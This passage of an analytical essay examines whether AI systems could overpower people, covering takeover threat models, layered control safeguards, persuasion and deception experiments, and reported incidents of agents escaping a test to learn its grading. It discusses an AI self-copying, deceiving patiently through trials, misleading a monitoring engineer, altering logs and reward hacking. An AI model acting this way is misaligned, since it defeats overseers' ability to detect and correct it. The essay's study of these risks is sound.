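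A reader commenting in the online magazine The Argument objects that people differ too little in intelligence for these figures to show what a large difference would do, and adds that even among people, the more intelligent tend to get more of what they want. Grace anticipated the first objection and answered it with chess ratings. The best and worst human players are about 2,000 points apart, while the gap between random moves and amateur play is, by rough guesses, 400 to 2,800 points. The range of human ability is therefore large compared with the distance below it.

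Her answer works for chess but only partly for intelligence. Strong players have practised for thousands of hours and beginners have not, so much of the gap comes from training. The ratings also show how far people are from random play, but not what happens far above the best of them. The figures on income and politics suggest that somewhat greater intelligence brings only modest power to someone living in the same society as everyone else, but they are weak evidence about a system as far beyond people as the chess programs are.

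### Plans that run for years

Barak and Edelman accept that AI systems will surpass people in programming, hacking, marketing and parts of science. They doubt that AI systems will also be better at running a company or a country for years, and they use the phrase "3-dimensional chess" in their title to mock the idea of winning through a strategy too deep for people to follow.

Their reason is that the world is too unpredictable for very deep plans to help much. A powerful computer can forecast the weather over the next days or weeks better than simple rules of thumb. Further ahead, the errors grow until its forecasts are no better than the historical average, and extra intelligence doesn't help. They expect the same of economies and politics, where the outcome depends on many people who are hard to predict.

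They also compare occupations, using scores that Dal Bó and colleagues took from the Swedish army's entrance tests. The figures cover men only:

| Occupation | Cognitive score (standard deviations above average) | Yearly earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
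| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Mayors | 0.6 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |

Barak and Edelman argue that if quick information processing were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of the population, about three standard deviations above average. Leaders actually score far below that. But the table also shows scores rising with the size of the firm, from 0.4 to 0.85, so ability seems to matter at least somewhat for leading larger organisations.

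A further argument is that systems are hard to train for long-term goals. In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions and receives a reward for success. If each step has some chance of leading to a dead end, the chance of reaching the reward shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. With a 1% chance of failure at each step, a system would get through 100 steps 37% of the time and 1,000 steps about 0.004% of the time. Games allow a system to return to an earlier position and try again, but the real world usually doesn't. The essay dates from 2022, when reinforcement learning had achieved little outside games. Agents that work for hours on one goal have since weakened the argument, though Barak and Edelman had goals lasting years in mind.

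They conclude that the relevant opponents of a scheming AI system are people with AI tools. Their example is a firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers competing against a firm run entirely by AI. Grace makes a similar point about AI art. A system that made art by itself would have been much faster than an artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist using the software of late 2022. She thinks AI agents keep an advantage in brief, fast tasks, where using a separate tool is a nuisance, but lose most of it in large, slow ones.

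One of Barak and Edelman's footnotes raises a difficulty. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of a person and a chess program regularly beat programs playing alone. Major tournaments for such teams seem to have stopped as programs improved, presumably because the human players no longer contributed anything. The human chief executive could likewise stop contributing if AI systems became good enough at judgement.

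A takeover also probably doesn't need the kind of plan Barak and Edelman describe. Money, computers and allies are useful in almost any future, so an AI system could collect them without predicting much, and adjust as events unfolded. Barak and Edelman argue convincingly that nobody could plan such a campaign in detail years ahead, but successful politicians and generals rarely have such plans.

### The argument from corporations

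Grace tests the usual case for AI danger by applying it to corporations. Corporations pursue goals that differ from what is good for people, and nobody knows how to give them exactly the right ones. They can do things far beyond any individual's ability, and they seek money and influence. If these premises were enough to show that AI systems would take control of the future, they would also show that corporations would. Corporations cause real problems, but few people expect them to end humanity.

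One can avoid the conclusion by pointing to a difference between corporations and AI systems. Perhaps corporations are safe because they are made of people, or because they aren't clever or coherent enough. Grace accepts this, but says the argument about AI must then rely on that difference explicitly. Soares gave one in the same tweet, saying that people can't be combined into a superintelligent corporation. Adding staff brings more meetings and more conflicting aims, and any one company employs only a small part of humanity.

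The most relevant difference for a contest is probably that corporations need human employees. An accountant can refuse an order or go to the police, which limits what a company can secretly do against everyone else. A firm staffed by copies of one AI system might not have that check. Even human staff don't always provide it, since the East India Company came to rule much of India with an army of mostly Indian soldiers.

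### One system or many

Grace's best guess is that AI systems would easily be better than people at absorbing humanity's stock of knowledge and at coordinating, the things that make societies powerful. She has some reservations about knowledge, because people pick up unwritten habits from each other, and a factory embodies know-how that even its owner may not be able to explain. But she thinks AI systems could learn these things too if people gave them the same opportunities, and concedes that her correction may then make little difference to the outcome.

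Grace's argument is therefore good against one somewhat superhuman system that outwits the world from a single computer, but much weaker against Karnofsky's population of copies, which would itself be something like a society. The estimates based on Grok 4's training ran from 16,000 to 790,000 copies, a range that includes the size of the Manhattan Project's workforce. Much of that workforce built and ran the plants, which is physical work that copies of a language model couldn't do. For the rest of the work, Grace's factor of a hundred thousand no longer protects humans if the copies can cooperate.

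Critics of Grace also object that developers won't stop at "somewhat superhuman" systems, and that a more capable one could eventually overpower the society of 2022. The reply is that society won't stay as it was in 2022 either. A modern soldier could defeat a troop of medieval ones, but no soldier can take over even a small city alone, because everyone else's weapons have improved as well.

Barak returned to this idea in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025). By then he expected AI systems to reach roughly human level within two to four years and to exceed it in a growing number of ways, but he still thought humanity could survive a hostile superintelligence. His example is North Korea, which has more than 50 nuclear weapons by some estimates. With those weapons it might have ruled the world 200 years ago, but today it is poor and isolated because its neighbours and rivals are also strong.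 He argues that the outcome depends on relative power, which he proposes measuring roughly by the computing power that attackers and defenders each use. He adds that very large attacks may be disproportionately hard, since killing a thousand people at once is harder than killing them in many smaller attacks.

Barak concedes that a single superintelligence with no rivals would doom humanity if that were its goal. His argument therefore requires that most of the powerful AI systems actually work for the defenders. If they sided with each other instead, as Karnofsky supposes, the computing power that Barak counts as defence would belong to the attackers.

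If this view is right, AI systems with roughly human abilities would gain power slowly, and mostly because people gave it to them. Grace describes a future in which AI systems at first do a tiny fraction of the world's thinking, mostly on tasks people set. Several decades later they do most of it, but by then people have long experience of dealing with their attempts to gain power. In 2022 she still considered a catastrophe a reasonable concern, though she couldn't see how anyone would come to think it overwhelmingly likely.

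A slow transfer of power gives people time to refuse, but each decision along the way may look harmless. A company deciding whether to let an AI agent manage its accounts doesn't ask how many other companies have already done so, and it may lose business to them if it refuses.

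## The case that machines, power supplies and overseers hold AI systems back

The third position starts from the fact that AI systems depend on people to buy their chips, maintain the buildings that house them and supply their electricity. On this view, people could withhold these things however cunning an AI system became, so its cunning would be no substitute for control of the physical world.

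This argument combines two claims that people often treat as one:

- AI systems can't do anything without physical means, such as chips, electricity, robots or people willing to act for them.
- People will keep control of those means.

Hardly anyone disputes that AI systems need physical means. Karnofsky assumes it in his scenario, where the AI copies put much of their effort into getting servers, buildings and human helpers. But someone can depend on other people and still have power over them. A dictator relies on others to grow his food and run the power stations, and he stays in charge as long as they obey him. AI systems' need for machines would therefore protect people only if people kept control of the machines. The claim that they would is a prediction about human behavior, and it needs evidence.

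### Mueller on superior calculation

Milton Mueller, a professor of public policy at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues against fears of an all-powerful AI in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), an article in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*. The Internet Governance Project, which he directs, lists three fallacies he finds in these fears: that a machine could have general intelligence like a human's, that it would have human-like goals and a wish to survive, and that superior calculation would give it unlimited control over physical resources and social institutions. Only the third concerns what would happen in a contest.

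According to Georgia Tech's account of the article, Mueller thinks a misbehaving system could escape human control only if it had a power source, the infrastructure to maintain itself, and something like robots to act for it. A data centre alone would not be enough. He adds that the laws of physics limit how large a machine can be and how much it can compute.

But a takeover requires only enough control over resources to stop people from reversing it, not "unlimited" control. No government has ever had unlimited control over resources, yet many have conquered their neighbours. Physical limits also apply to the defenders' machines, so we can't tell from them which side would be stronger.

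Mueller's other main point is that people can correct AI systems that misbehave. He discusses a program that learned, in a boat-racing video game, to go in circles because this scored more points than finishing the race. He thinks this showed a flaw in the scoring, which programmers could fix, not that the program had a will of its own. He compares the program to regulated companies that find ways to obey the rules while doing harm.

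The boat is an easy case because anyone watching could see it going in circles, and nobody lost anything by stopping it. In a contest, people would have to find the fault in a system that was trying to hide it. The comparison with regulation is also less comforting than Mueller intends, because companies often employ lobbyists to keep a profitable loophole open. An AI system that made its owner a lot of money might have human defenders too.

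He also argues that AI is many applications, each with its own laws and experts. Medical regulators can oversee AI in medicine, while copyright law covers the data that developers collect. Specialists are probably better at spotting problems in their own field. But developers now sell the same general-purpose model to hospitals, banks and law firms, so a hidden fault could affect all of them while each regulator saw only a small part of it.

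### Capability and power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say much more about how people could keep control. They call AI "normal" because they think it resembles electricity or the internet, which changed the world but spread gradually and remained tools.

They distinguish an AI system's capability from its power, which they define as "the ability to modify one's environment". A chess program on a disconnected laptop plays chess far better than any person but has almost no power. A thermostat has very little capability but controls the temperature of a building.

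Narayanan and Kapoor then divide the path to disaster into two steps. In the first, AI systems gain power as they become more capable, and in the second, that power leads to people losing control. They expect capability to keep growing indefinitely. Researchers who worry about superintelligence tend to assume that a sufficiently capable system will get power somehow, so they concentrate on alignment, or giving the system aims that people would approve of. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent capable systems from getting dangerous amounts of power.

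They think this is feasible partly because, like Barak and Edelman, they expect people who use AI tools to keep up with AI systems. They predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, and they say control will be much easier if this prediction is right. Even their case for controlling the machines therefore depends partly on how well people resist manipulation.

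### Slow deployment

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, even if the technology itself improves quickly. They give several reasons:

- **Safety.** They reviewed about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about individuals by predicting what will happen to them, such as whether someone will commit a crime. Most still relied on statistical methods that were decades old. More complex methods can fail in ways that testers miss. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis had done well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. Its clues included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.
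- **Organisations.** Electricity did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, because factories had to reorganise themselves around production lines to benefit from it.
- **Learning from experience.** The game-playing program AlphaZero took only hours to master chess by playing against itself. Self-driving cars took over two decades, because developers couldn't let them learn by crashing.
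- **Light use.** In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

Slow deployment would keep people in charge of more physical resources for longer and let them test each system in minor jobs before trusting it with important ones. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it stole them, its owners would shut it down long before anyone let it run a factory.

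This kind of trial catches careless systems, but a system that deceives patiently would pass it by behaving well. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an important engineering problem that developers can work on throughout a system's use. Defenders can look inside an AI system, which they can't do with a human suspect, and better AI also improves the tools for detecting deception.

They also think the market rewards caution. Waymo, which had a strong reputation for safety, became the leader in self-driving cars, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. But they concede that this did not happen with social media, because it is much harder to prove that a recommendation algorithm caused harm than that a car caused a crash. An AI system secretly gathering resources would be more like the recommendation algorithm.

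The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that control without alignment is enough. Narayanan still held the first view in a 2026 Persuasion interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*. He expected the main effects to take decades because of the many bottlenecks between a more capable system and its use in the economy.

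Even if he is right about the economy as a whole, a contest could depend on a few unusually quick adopters. AI developers are the obvious example, since they use their own agents before anyone else can and run many of the machines those agents would need. The Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'* quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying that escaped agents took over a large part of OpenAI's computing infrastructure in 2026.

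Armed forces could be another exception. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis because it involves secret capabilities and needs separate study. This is reasonable for an essay about the economy, but it leaves out the organisations that control most weapons.

### Several layers of defence

Narayanan and Kapoor think that having a person approve everything an AI system does usually fails as a way to control it, because the person starts approving requests without reading them, or the company loses business to a less careful competitor. They prefer to combine several partial safeguards, many of which engineers already use for other software.

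Suppose a company lets an AI agent pay its bills. The company could give the agent access to only one account with a small balance, a practice that security engineers call least privilege. It could block any payment above a fixed sum and stop all payments automatically if their number jumped. A simpler program could check each invoice, and a two-day delay would let the staff cancel a suspicious transfer. The agent would have to defeat most of these safeguards to steal much money.

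Other defences protect potential victims without requiring control over the attacker. An email filter can block a fraudulent message whether a person or an AI system wrote it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect such measures to help against both AI systems with bad aims and criminals who use AI.

How much protection the layers add depends on whether they fail independently. Suppose there are five safeguards and each has a 20% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all five fail is:

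0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.00032, or about 1 in 3,000

But if a single cause can defeat all five safeguards, such as an administrator who gives the agent full access to save time, the chance could be as high as 20%. These numbers are invented to illustrate why a clever opponent would look for whatever the safeguards have in common, which will often be a person.

Narayanan and Kapoor returned to the subject in September 2026 in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, an essay in their newsletter. Two months earlier, hundreds of OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how the test was being graded. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that known methods of control would have prevented this, but also that controlling AI agents is "not a solved problem". They write that as agents improve, people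 will be able to control them only with enough investment. They call for research on better methods, work to turn existing research into usable tools, and changes within companies so that staff use those tools.

This is more guarded than the 2025 essay, which said that staying in control didn't require drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. Narayanan and Kapoor remain cautiously optimistic, but their optimism now explicitly depends on what companies and governments choose to do. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* gives some reason for doubt. The institute ran two exercises in 2025 in which participants acted out a loss of control at an AI company, and it concluded that existing monitoring and response lagged well behind what the models could do. Although such exercises can expose missing plans, they can't show how often real staff would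 fail.

### Checkpoints for intervention

In newspapers and interviews, people often make a simpler argument, that humanity would have many chances to stop a dangerous AI system before it could do its worst. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, call this the Checkpoints for Intervention argument and reconstruct it roughly as follows:

1. A superintelligent AI system could threaten humanity only after passing several distinct checkpoints.
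2. These include people deciding to build it, giving up control of the resources it needs, fully automating the economy and giving it access to weapons of mass destruction. A further checkpoint is whether people can still shut it down once it becomes a threat.
3. At every checkpoint, people have an opportunity to intervene.
4. Therefore, people can prevent the threat by making the right decisions at these points.

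The paper draws the argument from several writers. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about an all-powerful, malevolent computer is not to build one. The AI researcher Blake Richards and his co-authors point out that a superintelligence would at first depend on people for energy and chips, much as people depend on plants for oxygen. They think it would therefore want to preserve humanity. Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, suggested in 2016 that people would notice if an AI system tried to wipe them out and would turn off the computers. By 2023 he was warning that AI could threaten humanity's existence, though mainly through people misusing it.

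Swoboda and colleagues agree that human decisions matter, but they doubt that checkpoints would hold back a superintelligence once someone had built it. Such a system could make money on financial markets, impersonate people and break into military networks, so it would not need anyone to grant it access. It could also store copies of itself in many places and become so embedded in power grids and banks that shutting it down would hurt everyone who relied on them.

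They see more promise in the decision whether to build the system, but note two difficulties. People might not recognise that a system was dangerous, because new abilities can appear unexpectedly and methods for studying a model's inner workings can mislead. People would also have to cooperate. In 2023 an open letter asked AI companies to pause their largest projects for six months, and no leading company did.

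Swoboda and colleagues' objection about later checkpoints depends heavily on their definition of superintelligence. They use Bostrom's, under which such a system greatly exceeds people in almost every domain, including planning and persuasion. Mueller would reply that they assume what he disputes, that superior thinking is enough to obtain resources. The objection is also weaker for AI systems that are only about as good as skilled people, because skilled criminals who try to hide servers and money from the police often get caught.

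The conclusion also does not fully follow from the third step, because people can use an opportunity only if they recognise it, and a gradual transfer of power offers few obvious moments to stop it.

The point about dependence is also weak because an AI system could depend on people and still control them, as farmers do with cows. Dependence gives the system a motive to keep people alive, which is some protection against extinction, but no motive to leave them in charge.

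### What it takes to keep control

Operators need more than an off switch to control an AI system. If a system running in a large data centre begins copying itself to machines elsewhere, the operators can cut the power, but first they have to realise what is happening. Somebody with the authority to shut down the building then has to believe them and accept the disruption to every customer whose work runs there. If the copies have reached other companies' machines, those companies have to act as well, and some may be in countries with hostile governments.

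If many people controlled the machines, no single mistake would give an AI system control of them all, but a complete shutdown would require many more people to agree. Narayanan and Kapoor want powerful AI to be widely available, because defenders need it and because concentrating control creates a single point of failure. They admit that wide availability could make a superintelligence harder to contain.

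AI systems might not need to take control of the off switch if they could mislead the people who operate it, or if they had made themselves so useful that shutting them down would be a disaster. People's control of the machines therefore depends partly on their skill at spotting deception and acting together, even though that control was supposed to make the skill unnecessary. Control also depends on how long AI systems continue to need human workers, and forecasts of that differ widely.

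## Whether AI systems can out-persuade people

AI systems have beaten champion debaters and professional fundraisers at persuasion in written conversation. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction remains unsettled because it was about getting people to act against their own interests, and researchers have mostly tested small favours, such as giving up part of a £1 bonus or signing a petition.

### Debaters, canvassers and online workers

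*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which AI systems competed with human persuaders. They included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, and the researchers registered their plans before collecting the data.

In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person, and then rated it again. Nobody told them which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics. A typical policy conversation lasted 14 minutes.

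The baseline persuaders were 132 randomly chosen online workers. The other groups were more skilled and had good reason to try hard. One group consisted of the 87 best performers in a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. Another consisted of 56 elite debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The last group was 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, and a typical one had held about 10,000 such conversations.

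The table shows how far each group moved opinions compared with the control group, and how much further the AI systems moved them:

| Persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Laypeople selected by tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

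The AI's own effect was about 13 points, enough to move someone from 45 to 58 on the scale, or from mild opposition to mild support. Of the people who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking with an AI system, compared with 24–34% for the human groups.

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters returned for eight hours with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against it, see how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person's view, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect grew by only 1.0 point, which could be chance. The AI's lead of 4.1 points comes from the second experiment alone, and the comparable figure before coaching was 6.0. The best of the 275 laypeople and debaters, a coached debater, was 4 points below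 the AI average.

### Speed and volume

The AI systems' replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. To find out whether length and speed explained the result, Hackenburg and colleagues made some of the AI systems write replies of about 55 words and wait about 92 seconds before sending each one. These systems only tied with the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way.

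The team also counted factual claims and found that an unrestricted AI system made about 37 in a conversation and a restricted one about 12. Across the human and AI groups, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness very closely. Participants rated the restricted systems lower mainly on the strength of their arguments and how much they taught, and less on how well they seemed to understand them.

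The AI systems won by giving people more reasons in 14 minutes than a person could type, and they didn't need to find anyone's hidden weakness. That is fairly different from the master manipulator Bostrom and Yudkowsky have in mind.

That kind of advantage is fairly easy to limit where somebody controls the conversation. A power company could require any AI system that asks its engineers for a decision to do so in fifty words and to wait a minute and a half between messages. But this rule would only reduce the AI to the level of a coached champion, whose effect was about twice that of a random layperson. It wouldn't limit how many engineers the system could talk to at once, and it wouldn't apply to messages sent to their private phones.

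The experiment's rules also made persuasion harder for the humans. Nobody could copy and paste, and the human persuaders couldn't type while waiting for a reply. The rules were reasonable, since people might otherwise have pasted in AI-written text. In a real contest, though, defenders could prepare answers in advance or use AI tools of their own, as Barak and Edelman expect them to. A debater with such a tool could presumably produce as many claims as the AI did.

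### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier and larger set of experiments, in which 19 language models argued about 707 political issues with 76,977 people in Britain. The results suggested that the quantity of information matters most to persuasion.

In these experiments, giving the models information about the person they were talking to made them only 0.4 points more persuasive on average, though many people worry that AI systems will tailor their arguments to each listener's personality. Telling a model to use facts and evidence helped much more. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as it could. Telling it to appeal to the listener's moral values worked less well than that basic instruction.

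Larger models were more persuasive, but each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added only about 1.6 points. Training after the initial stage made more difference. Two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size, but that OpenAI had trained differently after that stage, were 3.5 points apart.

The researchers also trained models for persuasion directly. They used 56,283 conversations to teach a second model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and the second model picked the most promising one. This raised the persuasive effect of a small model that anyone can download from about 6 points to about 9, roughly the level of a version of GPT-4o released in 2024.

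These results bear on Grace's question about headroom. If the trend with size continued, a hundred times more computing power would add only about 3 points, far from a sudden jump to irresistible persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the best combination of everything they tried would shift people's views by about 16 points, or 26.5 among those who began by disagreeing. But they tested only techniques that people had already thought of, in single conversations about politics. A system that could experiment on millions of users might find better techniques.

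The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, fact-checking rated 62% of its claims as accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The errors probably didn't make the models more persuasive, since one model that was told to make information up made more false claims but persuaded people no better.

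Persuaders therefore seem to lose little by sticking to the truth, but they also lose little by being careless or dishonest. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether people felt that the persuader had lied or made things up.

### Spoken conversation

The debaters typed about 34 words a minute. People usually speak at about 150, and an AI system that talks has to keep to a pace its listener can follow, so its advantage over people would probably be smaller in speech. People might also gain from a sympathetic voice or a face, although Hackenburg and colleagues cite studies in which political messages were only slightly more persuasive as video than as text.

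AI systems can influence people's opinions through spoken conversation. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) assigned 616 people in Britain either to talk aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes or to record their own views as a control. The topic was whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough, which participants rated from 0 to 10. The researchers told some versions of the model which side to take but never told it to persuade anyone. Opinions moved 0.96 points towards "not far enough" when the model took that side, and 0.38 points towards "too far" when it took the other. A version with no assigned side still moved people 0.37 points towards "not far enough".

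The last figure is the most relevant to a contest because it suggests that a model can shift its users' views without being asked to. Participants also rated the conversations as about equally persuasive whichever side the model took, although the actual effects differed greatly. People may be poor judges of how much a pleasant conversation has influenced them. Flattery, which appeared in most of the conversations, was associated with liking the conversation more, but not with changing one's mind.

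The study covers one topic and a model that OpenAI has since retired. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) also reports that AI persuaded people in audio, but its test was smaller, with 24 participants who could read a transcript as they talked. Neither study included human persuaders, so AI systems' lead in text may not carry over to phone calls or meetings.

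### How long the effects last

In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of the change in people's opinions remained a month after they talked with GPT-4o. In September 2026, 2,782 participants from the expert experiments rated the policies again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

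Changes in moral judgement might last longer. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), short discussions with a chatbot made people judge wrongdoing more leniently or more harshly, and the effect was slightly larger two weeks later. Two weeks is too short to know whether the effect would have faded like the others.

The fading of persuasive effects would be an obstacle to an AI system that needed public support for years, for instance to stop voters from removing it from the power grid, but it would matter much less to one that needed only a single decision in an afternoon. An AI system that people use every day could also keep renewing its influence, which researchers have only begun to study. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes a trial in which participants talked with ChatGPT daily for 28 days. Their preferences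 about using AI for emotional support shifted even when they had not chosen to use it that way. *Talk2AI* (2026) provides over 30,000 turns of repeated persuasive conversations, which should help researchers find out whether the effects build up.

### From an opinion to an act

The second set of 2026 experiments measured something closer to action than a small increase in agreement with a policy. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI systems ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. People counted as having signed only if they went to another website and entered their name and email address. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second.

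The approaches that changed the most minds were not the ones that gained the most signatures, and the two effects showed no significant correlation across versions of the chatbot. Providing information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions, but it gained the fewest signatures of the eight strategies in the second study. The chatbot mainly changed the opinions of people who had not supported the cause, and mainly increased signatures among people who already did.

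So the debating results don't show that AI systems would also be better than people at getting others to do things, but an AI system was better in the one direct test. In the fourth of the expert experiments, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. They first talked with an AI system or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. When the team offered the same people a new £1 about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

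An AI could be more persuasive over a longer relationship. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) imitated a romance-baiting scam, in which criminals befriend someone online for weeks and then talk them into a fraudulent investment. Twenty-two volunteers exchanged messages with two partners for a week, believing both were people. One was an AI agent that made typing errors, paused before answering and got in touch after long silences. On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of the volunteers (about ten people), and the human partners persuaded 18% (about four).

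The study was very small, and the two partners recommended different apps. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, whereas real scammers practise for months. The volunteers had agreed to spend at least 15 minutes a day on each partner. Still, they sent 70–80% of their messages to the AI, and one volunteer who asked it whether it was using AI believed its denial.

Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people who had worked inside scam operations, many of them victims of trafficking. About 87% of the staff at one site did the early work of finding victims and winning their trust. Senior specialists then took over to get the money, because this step required improvisation and mistakes were expensive. The gangs already use language models for some of the early work but still want a skilled person for the last step. This is some evidence that persuading someone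 to hand over their savings is harder than winning their trust, though the gangs may simply be cautious about new tools.

None of these experiments asked anyone to betray an employer, break the law or risk their life. People have more to lose by agreeing to such requests than by signing a petition, and those in positions of trust have usually also committed in advance to refusing. A guard who can't answer every claim can still refuse, and can also ask a colleague, whereas participants in these experiments heard one persuader with nobody arguing the other side.

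### The case that people are hard to persuade

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in his 2020 book *Not Born Yesterday* that people are much less gullible than most of us suppose. He gives an evolutionary argument in Upworthy Science's *In The Fake News Era, Are We Too Gullible?*: it would make no sense for humans to have evolved to be easily manipulated, because anyone who was would be in serious trouble. Henrich makes a similar point about defences against false teaching.

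Mercier supports this with failures of mass persuasion. University of New England's *Not Born Yesterday*, a summary of one of his talks, gives examples ranging from Nazi propaganda to American presidential campaigns. In Freethink's *Hugo Mercier says we've been misinformed about misinformation*, he cites a study in which companies that doubled their television advertising budgets sold about 1% more. Political advertisements also had only a small effect on voting preferences in randomised experiments with 34,000 people during the 2016 US presidential election.

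In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), the political scientists Nyhan, Pan, Siegel and Velez extend this scepticism to AI. They expect most people to keep paying little attention to political news and think it will remain difficult to change public opinion durably at scale. Ben Tappin, who worked on all three sets of Hackenburg's experiments, adds in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that a message's effect on the public depends on how many people see it as well as on how persuasive it is. A message that is twice as persuasive but reaches a tenth as many people has a fifth of the total effect. Participants in the experiments were paid for their attention, and few people would otherwise spend 14 minutes on dense argument about housing policy.

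The sceptics are probably right about campaigns that have to reach people who aren't interested. But AI systems have an unusual advantage, because hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, many of them for advice. Mercier also accepts that people can be persuaded by someone who has earned their trust over a long time, shown real expertise and offered sound arguments. A good AI assistant could do all of this honestly for years before it misled anyone. The finding that people hardly noticed false claims is evidence against his view that people evaluate what they hear well, at least when the claims come quickly and from a stranger.

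### A few people in the right places

A takeover might not require mass persuasion. An advertiser who changes one mind in a thousand has wasted most of the budget, but an AI system that can contact a million people and needs only a few helpers might manage with a far lower success rate. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* of *Not Born Yesterday* also objects that the failure of propaganda in modern states is weak evidence of how well humans persuade or deceive in general, because people did not evolve among competing strangers with mass media.

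Whether this reply works depends on whether the AI system can choose whom to persuade. Scammers can write to enormous numbers of people and drop anyone who seems poor or suspicious, so the losses they cause reflect how susceptible the easiest targets are, not the average person. An AI system that needed somebody to rent a server could search in the same way, and the petition results suggest that it should look for people who already sympathise. If it needed the engineer on duty at a particular data centre, it would have to persuade that person, however resistant they were. Knowledge may not protect the engineer much, since the AI's lead over human persuaders was still 5.4 points among participants who knew more about the issue, compared with 7.0 among those who knew less.

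The engineer may not have to betray anyone, either. Suppose a monitoring program reports that an AI system is copying itself to outside machines, and the system replies with a long, plausible explanation of why this is a false alarm. A conscientious engineer who believed the explanation would leave the system running. The system then only has to change an opinion about a fact, which is much closer to what AI systems have done well in these experiments than persuading someone to betray their employer. Hackenburg and colleagues mention a similar danger, that AI systems with bad aims could influence the people who audit them. Unlike the participants in the experiments, an engineer has logs to check and colleagues to ask, but checking helps only if the AI system hasn't also altered the logs.

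## Whether people or AI systems are the better deceivers

A deceiver has to make a case, as an honest persuader does, but also has to keep a false story consistent while someone looks for flaws in it. The AI systems' success in the persuasion experiments therefore doesn't settle whether they would be good at lying to people who expect lies. In a contest, AI systems might mislead the people guarding them, and those people might also feed the systems false information or set traps for them.

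### Cicero and the board game Diplomacy

The best-known early case is Cicero, a program that Meta built to play the board game Diplomacy and announced in 2022. Seven players command the European powers just before the First World War. They negotiate in private and then submit their moves, and their promises are not binding. Cicero negotiated in ordinary English and scored more than twice the human average in an online league, and newspapers praised its trickery.

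The league results couldn't show whether Cicero won because of its messages or its moves. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) separated the two effects in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*. They first ran 180 games among copies of Cicero. In each game, three copies could communicate in full English, in messages limited to game actions, or only with random messages from old games. Starting as France rather than Russia added 2.8 supply centres, the territories that decide who wins. The best form of communication added only 0.2 centres compared with random messages, too little to distinguish from zero.

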